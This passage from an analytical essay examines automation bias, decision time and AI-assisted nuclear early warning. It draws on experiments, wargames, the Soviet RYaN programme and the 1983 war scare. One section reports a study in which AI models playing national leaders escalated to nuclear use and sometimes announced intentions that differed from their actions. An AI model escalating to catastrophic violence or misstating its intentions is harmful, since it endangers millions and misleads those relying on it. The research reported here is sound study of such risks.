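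The same commentary warns that leaders in a hurry tend to "lock in" on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first frantic days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them. An automated assessment would be among the first things a president heard, and he would not have days to reconsider.

### Whether aversion to nuclear use outweighs deference

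The strongest reply to the critics is that a president would look for any reason not to launch, because he would be ordering the deaths of perhaps millions of people. History partly supports this. Officers dismissed every false alarm of 1979 and 1980, and Petrov, who thought the odds were even, chose the explanation that didn't lead to war.

If a leader thinks that launching on a false alarm would be k times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, he should launch only if the probability of a real attack is greater than k / (k + 1). He needs to be more than 99.9% sure if k is 1,000, and more than 99.999% sure if k is 100,000.

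Suppose the program shows a 99.99% chance of attack. A president with the lower threshold would launch if he took that number at face value, even though he thinks a mistaken launch is a thousand times worse than the alternative. In the earlier example, a badly calibrated program could show that figure in peacetime when the real chance of an attack was about 0.1%. His aversion to a mistaken launch raises the probability he requires before launching, but it doesn't help him judge whether the score is accurate. It protects him only if it also makes him doubt the score, or if it is so strong that no score would be enough.

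Some leaders may be that averse. A president who had privately resolved never to launch on warning would not launch on a false alarm, however confident the software was, and faster assessment would make little difference to him. But nobody can count on every leader having made that resolution, especially in a country that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike. For a leader there, k may be fairly small, because failing to launch could leave the country unable to retaliate.

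Aversion could also encourage deference in the other direction. A president who desperately wants the warning to be false may do little checking before accepting a program's assessment that it is. As with Sankaran's false-alarm software, dismissing a real warning is a much better mistake than believing a false one if his submarines are secure.

Measuring the size of these effects requires experiments, because there are too few historical cases and people remember them mainly for how they ended.

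### Training, displays and required dissent

Each of the three cases suggests a different safeguard. The friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 most obviously suggest training, and Horowitz and colleagues report that Patriot operators now practise on similar scenarios. Warning officers could do the same. If the attack in every exercise is real, officers learn that the machine is always right, so planners would have to include convincing false warnings, ideally often enough that nobody could guess whether a warning was real. Presidents and their advisers would be harder to train because they have little time for it.

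Training doesn't help much when a crew has no other evidence to consult, and the Patriot battery's crew had almost none. In such cases, engineers need to give operators more information or the organization needs to change its rules.

Better displays might have helped on the Vincennes. Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that the captain wouldn't have to rely on someone calling it out. In missile warning, the list of missing evidence suggested earlier could replace a percentage, with a line such as "no radar track, expected since minute 9" next to the verdict.

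Officials could also require someone to disagree. On the Vincennes an officer correctly suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but no procedure obliged anyone to look into it. Crowe wanted a senior air-defence officer to confirm or reject important reports, especially any that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. A nuclear version might give one officer the raw sensor data, withhold the software's assessment from him, and have him make the best case to the president that the warning is false. This would be a sensible use of some of the time saved by faster software. If he took a minute, the president in the illustrative budget would have 6.5 minutes left, compared with 6 with neither the software nor the dissent.

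If an officer's duty is to argue against every warning, his listeners may learn to ignore him. He would probably be more persuasive if he could also say that he had found nothing wrong with one.

Amoroso and colleagues add that commanders should divide responsibility clearly, so that nobody can use the system's recommendation as an excuse. A government could go further and promise not to punish an officer who calls a warning false in good faith. Officers would have to believe the promise, and remembering cases like Petrov's reprimand over paperwork could make them doubt it.

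## What survey experiments and wargames have found

Researchers can measure deference to a machine by having it give people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. So far they have mostly tested students and volunteers rather than officials, using pictures of aircraft rather than missile warnings. Other researchers have studied how people choose a nuclear response, how foreigners react to automated launch systems, and how AI models behave when they play the leaders in a nuclear crisis.

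### Following a machine's wrong answer

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from pictures whether military aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants learned three features to look for, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then judged ten more pictures under a time limit, with parts of each aircraft hidden.

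After most answers, a supposed team member offered a second opinion. The researchers described this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was right. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment changed their answer 23% of the time. Among those who heard from the algorithm, the rate was about 25% for people with a middling background in AI, about 20% for people with the least background and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If leaders are similar, the riskiest president would be one who had used AI enough to like it without learning how it fails.

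Changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, because the advice was sometimes correct. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI were right about half the time when they changed their answers, no better than chance. Those with the most background were right nearly 70% of the time. So knowledge of AI seems to have made people warier and also helped them tell good advice from bad.

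Horowitz and Kahn's experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. In the harder rounds, people had 7 seconds instead of 10, and they changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. But the researchers also hid one of the three features completely in those rounds, and it is sensible to rely on an adviser when the picture no longer contains the answer. They didn't set out to test time pressure because they considered its effect well established by earlier research.

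### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public group.

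Those percentages understate deference because the AI's advice was apparently correct in about half of the rounds, where following it could not cause a mistake. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The cadets' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 12%.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make unjustified distrust much more common than unjustified trust. That would be a serious problem for the optimistic argument, since distrust also uses up the minutes saved, but the figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or about 519 rounds in total, which nearly matches the study's count of 516. That count therefore probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet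 who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The true rate of unjustified distrust may be much lower.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to evidence about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in training. For the public, the two rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. This is encouraging for efforts to train warning officers to match their trust in software to its reliability.

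Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove military training made the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task during practice, though they still did better than the public after the researchers adjusted for both. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the cadets took it three years later.

### From aircraft pictures to missile warnings

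These results count against the strongest form of the worry that a leader would gain minutes but accept the AI's assessment without using the extra time. Even civilians usually kept a right answer when the AI contradicted it. But participants had the advantage of looking at the picture and committing to an answer before they saw any advice, while a president hears the assessment first and has no picture of his own to compare it with. The cadets were more like the dissenting officer suggested earlier, who studies the raw sensor data without knowing the software's conclusion.

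The AI adviser was also wrong far more often than real warning software would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people wrongly deferred more often to an aid that was constantly accurate than to one whose accuracy varied. Officers who had worked for years with a nearly perfect system might therefore follow a wrong assessment more than 8% of the time.

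Higher stakes might reduce deference. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as a decision becomes more important. A warning officer would also usually have minutes instead of seconds, and colleagues to consult. It's hard to say which of these differences matters most, so the 8% and 18% are better evidence that deference exists and varies between groups than of how common it would be in a command centre.

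Neither experiment tested the other form of automation bias, overlooking a threat that the software has failed to report.

### Choosing a response in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute (IFSH) built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation of a president under attack, named after the president's card of launch codes. They ran it between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project. Participants learn that missiles seem to be on their way, and they have 15 minutes to decide whether to launch their own ground-based missiles before those are lost. The available strikes would kill between 5 million and 45 million people, according to IFSH's summary, *15 Minutes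 to Save the World*.

According to *"15 minutes to save the world"*, a Guardian article reposted by ISPR, Kütt said that most participants escalated and very few declined to respond. In a seminar announcement from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt describe their work as an experiment and two controlled observations. They conclude that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide facing an incoming nuclear strike.

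These are general descriptions without numbers. The project's page lists no counts and still gives 2024 as the expected date for results. In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did and of follow-up interviews, for release on 1 December 2025. Other researchers could use the transcripts to count how many participants chose each option and how many asked whether the warning was real.

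If Kütt's description is right, his participants had about twice the seven minutes in Blair's timeline, and most still chose to strike. This counts against the idea that leaders with more time will show more restraint. But there was no comparison group with more or less time, so it is unclear whether the extra minutes made participants more restrained. Some might have decided in the first minute, in which case a longer window would have made no difference to them.

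The simulation may also have encouraged people to launch. Anyone who puts on a headset to simulate a nuclear crisis has good reason to expect an attack, whereas a real president would know that every previous alarm had been false. Participants also received a menu of strikes, which may have made them think their task was to choose one. Former officials who tried the simulation found it frightening, which suggests that the stress was real but doesn't show that they would have made the same choice in office.

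*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, examines how people judge nuclear strikes that lead to different wartime outcomes. It finds no general human approach to using nuclear weapons and concludes that much depends on context, cognition and personal idiosyncrasies. It also looks at political identity, gender and how punitive people are.

This research dealt with limited war, not missile warning, but its finding bears on any claim that leaders' horror of nuclear war would outweigh their deference to a machine. If people differ widely in how much worse they consider a mistaken launch than a failure to respond, we could infer little about the person in office from an experiment's average result.

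### Wargames with a weakness in the command system

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), ran a series of wargames with military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. Some groups were able to exploit a cyber vulnerability in their opponent's nuclear command system during a tense crisis, and many of them used it. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Out of the Loop* (2025), report that in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

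The wargames are relevant to how an adversary's response could use up the minutes that automation saves. An AI program that merges data from many sensors gives an attacker another target, and a rival who believes they can corrupt it may be tempted to try. Officers who suspected tampering would then need more time to check each warning. Schwartz and Horowitz don't give the launch rate for groups without an exploit, so readers can't tell from the percentages how many launches the exploit caused. The players were also choosing whether to attack, not judging whether an attack on them was real.

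### How automated launch looks from abroad

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a nuclear threat seems more believable when a computer would carry it out. They asked British participants to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Everyone read that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Some also read that he had explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO did so. In one version of this threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected a NATO attack.

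An explicit threat worked better than a vague one, whoever or whatever controlled the launch. In the first study, the share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35% to 56%. The share willing to ignore it fell from 54% to 45%. The additional effect of automation was less consistent:

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
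|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Did it make people less willing to defy Putin? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, slightly |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by about 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

The wording explains some of the variation. Participants in the first study read that a computer "would make the final decision", a phrase the researchers dropped from the later studies to make the test harder. The politicians put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the launch was automated, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when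 a computer was in control, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

This study covers automated launch, and Schwartz and Horowitz leave automated early warning to future research. It still gives some idea of how a rival might react to American AI. Members of the public worried more about accidents when they were told that a computer was in charge, which fits the fear that automation on one side would alarm the other. But they didn't see Russia as more threatening, or want more military spending, than people who read about the same threat under Putin's control. Both measures were already high after any explicit nuclear threat, so a further rise would have been hard to detect.

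A survey about an explicit ultimatum doesn't test whether a foreign government would see a danger in warning software, which would make no threat and launch nothing. The government would have to infer the danger, as the Chinese researchers did with their 90-second scenario. Officials would make that inference, and they have better information than the public. The British politicians' answers are a reason to doubt that officials would share the public's fear of accidents. However, in an earlier survey of 85 experts from around the world, a large majority thought that technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation.

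### AI models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling more than 300 turns. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could differ from the action. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

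Payne scored the actions on a scale the models couldn't see. Nuclear alerts and posturing started at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear strikes at 850. All-out nuclear war scored 1,000. The scenario set an explicit deadline in twelve of the 21 games.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour dramatically:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
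| Median of its highest score in each game | 175 | 900 |
| Share of games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |
| Wins against the other two models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The other models didn't follow the same pattern. Claude's median peak was around 850 with or without a deadline, but its win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one. Gemini varied a good deal from game to game. It was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately, which it did by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because the program's simulated accidents raised its choices of 950 and 725 to the maximum.

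Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts, posturing or demonstrations, in 20 of the paper's 21 games (95%). This figure does not measure the use of nuclear weapons. Claude reached at least the tactical-use level in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%, which are very high rates by historical standards.

Payne admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenario, because he wrote them into particular crises. The samples are also small, and GPT-5.2's 17% is one game out of six. The deadlines were set in turns, not minutes, and a model doesn't have to think faster when few turns remain, so the games can't show how haste affects judgment.

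The games do suggest how a last chance to act might affect a decision. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before the deadline. More turns had only postponed the escalation. A president who expects to lose the silo missiles also faces a last chance to use them. If he behaved like GPT-5.2, he might wait through any extra minutes and launch just before they ran out.

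GPT-5.2's opponents, Claude and Gemini, misjudged it as well. Both predicted from its earlier restraint that it would hold back, even when their own reasoning included the danger of a sudden attack. Governments could make the same mistake if they used a rival's behaviour in slow crises to predict what it would do in a fast one.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating option they did choose was returning to the starting position, which they chose in only 6.9% of cases. Payne wonders whether training makes it easier for models to learn escalation than surrender. A human president facing a missile warning can simply wait, so the absence of concessions in the games is weak evidence about how a president would act.

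Older models had already shown signs of this aggression. Payne describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis that year and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Those models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly useful as history, but they do give a reason not to treat a model's decisions as a forecast of what an expert would decide.

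The games are more relevant to AI as an adviser. If Strategic Command used a language model to suggest responses during a warning, as in the near-real-time wargame that Hays imagines, mentioning a deadline might change the model's advice. A test without a deadline could miss this effect and make the model look cautious. Payne recommends testing models under different time conditions for this reason.

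### Students, officials and simulated stakes

Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who compared 162 experimental results from the public with results from elites. The effects were in the same direction in more than 98% of cases and of similar size in almost 90%. This suggests that experiments on the public are generally a reasonable guide to how elites respond. But Schwartz and Horowitz found some gaps between the two groups in their own results, and they note that other researchers have found relatively large ones on nuclear questions.

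The gaps between groups also suggest that training and experience can matter more than status. Cadets aged about 22 followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age, although the cadets had no command experience. Senior officers who trained before modern AI might do better because of their experience or worse because the tools are unfamiliar. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing mid-career and late-career officers next.

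A president is harder to study because he is one person, he usually has little practice with the warning system, and researchers are unlikely ever to recruit several presidents. The closest substitutes are probably former officials and the advisers who would join the emergency conference. Researchers could test them as a group, since they would receive a warning together, whereas the aircraft experiments tested people one at a time.

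Participants in all of these studies had little to lose. West Point's course director offered cadets bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Members of Parliament risked nothing by defying Putin in a questionnaire. Real danger might make people check a warning more carefully, or it might narrow their attention, as it seems to have done aboard the Vincennes. Virtual reality can reproduce some of the stress, but participants still know that nobody will die if they choose to strike.

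### Minutes and machine advice together

To find out whether AI would give a leader more time to deliberate, researchers would need to vary both the AI's help with the warning and the minutes available. None of these experiments did that. Several included a time limit, but in a way that leaves the effect of time unclear:

| Study | Time allowed | Complication | AI assessment of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
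| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | 10 or 7 seconds | Less of the aircraft was visible in the 7-second rounds | Yes |
| Weiner and Kütt | 15 minutes | Public summaries describe no longer or shorter version | None described |
| Payne | A set number of turns, or no deadline | The deadline came with a different scenario | No |

The aircraft experiments also measured what people decided but not how long they took. A participant who accepted the AI's advice at once counted the same as one who spent time comparing it with the picture, if both gave the same answer. The results therefore don't show whether AI advice would lengthen or shorten decisions about missile warnings.

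A workshop by the European Leadership Network, a security policy group, came closer to the setting of a nuclear decision. Pogrebna and Paul's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making* describes a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. The participants came from the network's programme for younger professionals and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. A prototype like this could help researchers study how people's biases interact with the machine's, but they would need a controlled comparison to measure how long people spend thinking.

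## Warning of an attack before launch

Once missiles are in flight, faster assessment could save a president at most 3 minutes in Blair's timeline. Some military officers hope that AI could also detect an adversary's preparations for an attack. Evidence of such preparations, hours to weeks before any launch, is strategic warning, as distinct from tactical warning, which is evidence that an attack has begun.

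A day's notice would give a president 1,440 minutes, 480 times the three minutes that faster assessment could save. The missile's flight time would not limit him, because the missile would still be on the ground. Saltini and colleagues use "strategic warning" more loosely, to include the satellites and radars that detect a launch. An official who says AI will improve strategic warning may therefore mean a gain of days or of seconds.

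### How software would detect preparations

A government preparing for nuclear war would probably do things that outsiders can see. It might drive missile launchers out of their garrisons, send submarines to sea, move leaders to bunkers or change how its forces communicate. Intelligence analysts call these signs indicators.

Engineers building an AI warning system would choose the indicators and gather data on them from sources such as satellite images and radio intercepts. The software would learn a normal pattern from months or years of data, such as how many submarines a navy usually keeps in port. It would compare each new observation with that pattern and alert analysts when the difference passed a threshold. The analysts, or another program, would then estimate the likelihood that the change meant an attack.

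Suppose a navy usually has 3 of its 10 missile submarines at sea and rarely more than 5. If satellite images show 7 empty berths, the software can detect the change with some confidence. But the berths look the same whether the submarines left for a war, an exercise or a safer harbour before a storm.

The more indicators analysts watch, the more often at least one will look abnormal. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, listed 292 of them. If each one strayed outside its normal range by chance on 1 day in 100, at least one would do so on 95% of days. Analysts could wait until ten strayed on the same day, which would happen by chance only about once in three years if the indicators were independent. But they aren't independent, because one large military exercise can change dozens at once.

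Analysts would struggle to estimate the probability of an attack because, as with missile warnings, they have no past nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state to learn from. Preparations for conventional wars are a poor substitute because an invasion requires massing troops near a border, while part of a nuclear force is always ready to fire.

### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

In December 2020 US Northern Command, which defends North America, began a series of trials called the Global Information Dominance Experiments. The first was a table-top exercise on AI alerts about the movements of major rival powers. Northern Command says several other commands took part, including Strategic Command. The second included live tests of data sharing, according to FedScoop's *Northern Command using data platform to better detect incoming threats*. In July 2021 eleven commands joined the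 third, whose scenario had a rival such as China or Russia threatening a supply route such as the Panama Canal.

General Glen VanHerck, then the head of Northern Command, used a car park to explain the method. Software learns the average number of cars at a place of interest and triggers an alert when the number changes. Staff then point another sensor there for a closer look. He said this gave commanders "days of advanced warning" (Defense One, *AI Gives ‘Days of Advanced’ Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment*, 2021).

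VanHerck stressed that the experiment used data from existing satellites, radars and other sources. The gain came from examining images within minutes that analysts might otherwise never have opened. This is probably the strongest case for using AI in the warning system, because the limit is how much data people have time to look at.

VanHerck's briefing, as Defense One reported it, included no figures for false or missed alerts, so it doesn't show how often the software would have been right. The threats were simulated, according to The Watch (2021), and the scenario was about supply lines, not a nuclear strike.

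VanHerck wanted earlier notice partly so that leaders could avoid a war. Breaking Defense reported that he expected AI to help diplomats as well as commanders. According to Air Force Magazine, he also wanted his staff to "move left of the threat" and stop it from reaching North America. The same alert could therefore lead to either diplomacy or an attack.

Private companies now sell similar forecasts. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article from 2026, describes Rhombus Power, a firm with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the firm, wrote that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American national security agencies did.

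In 2023 a Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions, of which 25,000 (78%) were accurate. It was wrong about 19 times a day. That accuracy rate is weak evidence of how well the product would predict an attack, because a program that forecast "no invasion today" for every country would be right far more often without ever warning of one.

### What a government could do with a day's notice

With a day's warning, a president could ask analysts to look for an innocent explanation, consult allies or call the other government. He could also send submarines to sea, disperse bombers and move the vice president somewhere safe. If a missile warning came later, these precautions would give him less reason to launch before he was sure the attack was real.

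Early notice can also calm a crisis by showing that an alarming movement is harmless. Rhombus officials told Politico that they had helped ease a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. This is the company's account of its own product, but the use it describes is sensible.

However, an adversary may be watching for the same precautions. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue for Soviet and East German intelligence, includes nearly all of them:

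| What a cautious president might do | What the KGB listed as a sign of attack |
|---|---|
| Call advisers to an emergency meeting | Extraordinary meetings of the National Security Council; many official cars parked at the White House |
| Consult allies | Unplanned visits to Washington by leading NATO politicians |
| Move to a safer place | Surprise departure of the president, his family and his close advisers from Washington |
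| Send submarines to sea | Rushed departure of missile submarines from their bases |
| Put bombers in the air | Patrol flights with nuclear weapons on board |

A government that reacts to strategic warning can therefore set off a strategic warning on the other side. If both governments disperse their forces as a precaution, each has stronger evidence that the other is preparing to attack. A call to the adversary's leader, which the KGB did not list, is the exception. The call may reveal what a country's sensors can see, and the other leader may lie, but he is unlikely to mistake it for preparation for an attack.

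### Left of launch

"Left of launch" operations, named for their position on a timeline, are attempts to stop a missile before it is launched, by cyberattack, sabotage or destroying the launcher. The New Republic traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo by the heads of the US Army and Navy. In 2019 a Trump administration review of missile defence listed attacks on launchers alongside interceptors and hardened shelters. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

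Planning to strike launchers creates a new deadline. In the earlier example of a mobile launcher, the president has 15 minutes from the first sighting to judge the evidence, decide and send the order, slightly less than the 17 minutes between launch and the decision deadline in Blair's timeline. The president may have known for days that a crisis was building, and could have used that time to decide whether he would ever order such a strike. But if he kept the option open, he would still have only minutes to make the final choice.

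Interest in these operations grew after the United States and Israel began the campaign against Iran described in CSIS's *Epic Fury* (2026) on 28 February 2026. According to Ynet's *Game-changer partnership*, Israeli drones waited near underground missile sites to hit missiles as they moved into launch position.

Forces hunting Iran's ballistic missile launchers often found one only after it had fired. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) explains that satellites quickly spot the heat of a launch and relay the location to drones and jets, while the crew races to hide the launcher. Finding the launcher this way can prevent its next launch but cannot stop the missile already in the air.

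By 9 March Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers, while analysts thought Iran might have 100 to 200 left. If both figures were right, the campaign had destroyed 60% to 75% of Iran's launchers. Four days later The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the number of launchers had hardly changed in a week of heavy bombing. Three weeks into the campaign, Iran was still attacking Israel and its Gulf neighbours, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

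In a conventional war this can count as a success. The Washington Times (2026) reported that General Frank McKenzie, a former head of US forces in the Middle East, said an attacker would want to fire 120 missiles at the American base in Qatar and that Iran had been unable to. Janes, a defence publisher, reported that an Israeli spokesman had made a similar claim about Israel's June 2025 war with Iran, saying that two Iranian barrages were half their planned size.

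The same result against a country with 100 nuclear launchers would leave it with 25 to 40, and its leaders would have strong reason to fire them. Iran had lost most of its air defences, so it was much easier to search than Russia or China would be.

The New Republic argues that the kind of AI-assisted intelligence used in the Iran campaign is now entering nuclear planning, and that promises to keep a human in control of nuclear launches do not address this danger. Its evidence of contracts and commanders' statements shows interest in the tools, but not that a president would use them against a nuclear power. But another government can't wait for proof that one would. The article quotes General Shanahan, who calls constant AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing", and Chinese researchers already fear it.

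### Project RYaN

The Soviet Union tried to build a strategic warning system in the 1980s. It called the project RYaN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack". Part of the motive was a shortage of minutes. The American President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the government later declassified, estimates how much warning Soviet leaders could expect of an attack with land-based missiles:

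| Period | Warning time |
|---|---|
| Before the early 1980s, with radars on the Soviet border | About 13 minutes |
| By 1983, with new satellites and long-range radars | About 30 minutes |
| From late 1983, after NATO deployed Pershing II missiles in West Germany | About 8 minutes for Moscow, by Soviet calculations |

Soviet planners believed that the Pershing II could fly 2,500 kilometres. Its real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. On paper, this mistake cancelled all the time that the new sensors had gained, plus another 5 minutes.

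The KGB began developing the project in 1979, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German intelligence documents with three commentaries. KGB head Yuri Andropov and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev announced it to senior KGB officers in May 1981.

In February 1983 Moscow sent its London office a list of 20 tasks, including checking how much blood the blood banks held and watching the heads of churches and banks. The catalogue of 292 indicators followed in 1984 and covered politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Officers were to look for former presidents arriving in Washington, museums closing and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three commentators, suspects the KGB was drawing on the memory of Hitler's invasion in 1941, when armies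 needed weeks to mobilize.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it. Headquarters took the reports seriously and asked for more, which he called "a vicious circle". A government that uses AI could repeat this mistake if it rewards staff only for finding signs of attack.

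KGB officials recognized some of these problems. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), a memo by East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, describes talks with the KGB's Major General Lev Shapkin. Shapkin worried that the large number of indicators might deceive his analysts. He also worried that an attack might show few of the signs, because about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always ready to fire. He wanted to keep only the indicators that an attacker couldn't avoid producing. The KGB also withheld the full list from officers abroad, partly to keep them from sending back formulaic reports.

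The KGB wanted computers to process the reports in real time, but Fischer finds signs that it never solved its problems with the software. He found no evidence that analysts gave the indicators numerical weights, and the documents don't show whether a set number of indicators would have counted as a warning of attack.

A separate KGB computer program called VRYAN did produce a score, but it measured the balance of power instead of signs of attack. It drew on more than 40,000 weighted pieces of data, according to Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. The Advisory Board reports that the program set American power at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and in critical danger below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

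KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so they used a measure of Soviet weakness to predict American behaviour. The Board suspects that the numbers appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all had trained as engineers. But it found no evidence that the Politburo made contingency plans based on the score.

### How serious the 1983 war scare was

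In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which officers practised releasing nuclear weapons. They used a new message format, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow told its offices in Western Europe that American bases had gone on alert, which they had not. The Soviet Union raised the readiness of its air forces in East Germany and Poland.

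Nate Jones, another of the three commentators, points out that the exercise and the troop movements around it matched several indicators in the KGB's catalogue. But the surviving catalogue is from 1984, so it can't show what KGB officers were checking in November 1983.

American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not fear a war and that their statements were propaganda. The Advisory Board disagreed in 1990. After more than 75 interviews, it believed that Soviet leaders had thought an American first strike was becoming more likely, perhaps under cover of an exercise. The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to have the review released, reads it as proof that the scare was real.

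The main challenge comes from Miles (2020), who argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during the exercise and that Warsaw Pact observers watched it fairly calmly. In 1981 Andropov had told East Germany's security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Fischer takes a middle position, that the Soviet leaders "were nervous but not to the point of shaking in their boots".

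Miles is probably right about RYaN itself. The KGB set up its central RYaN division only in July 1984, and the East Germans didn't begin collecting systematically until 1985. In November 1983 the KGB had officers sending in reports but hardly any system for assessing them. Soviet leaders could still have been afraid for other reasons. The higher alert is consistent with either a real fear of attack or a routine precaution during a tense exercise. The evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first is weak.

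General Perroots, who chose not to raise American readiness in reply to the Soviet alert, had received no guidance about what the alert might mean. The Board thought he and his colleagues had acted correctly "out of instinct". It recommended that analysts set out each plausible explanation, estimate its probability and say how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. With this method, analysts in 1984 could have judged that the Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still advised caution in case it was real. AI warning software could present its results in the same way.

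In April 1989, years after the crisis, Soviet officers were still sending monthly RYaN reports on signs of a surprise attack. The superpowers had by then agreed to eliminate the Pershing II. The last head of the KGB called the programme "window dressing".

### Would AI have judged the exercise better?

Modern software would have had some advantages over RYaN. It could have learned from earlier years that NATO held Able Archer every autumn, so it would have treated most of the activity as normal.

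But the 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones. The Board notes that it included live mobilization drills by some American forces in Europe. Good anomaly detection would have picked out these new features and could have raised a false alarm. To dismiss it, analysts would have needed to know what NATO intended, which they were more likely to learn from a spy at its headquarters than from counting aircraft.

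Software wouldn't exaggerate a threat to please a superior, as an analyst worried about their career might. But officials would still choose the indicators and thresholds, and a government that feared an attack would probably choose ones that trigger warnings easily.

### Why preparations are harder to judge than launches

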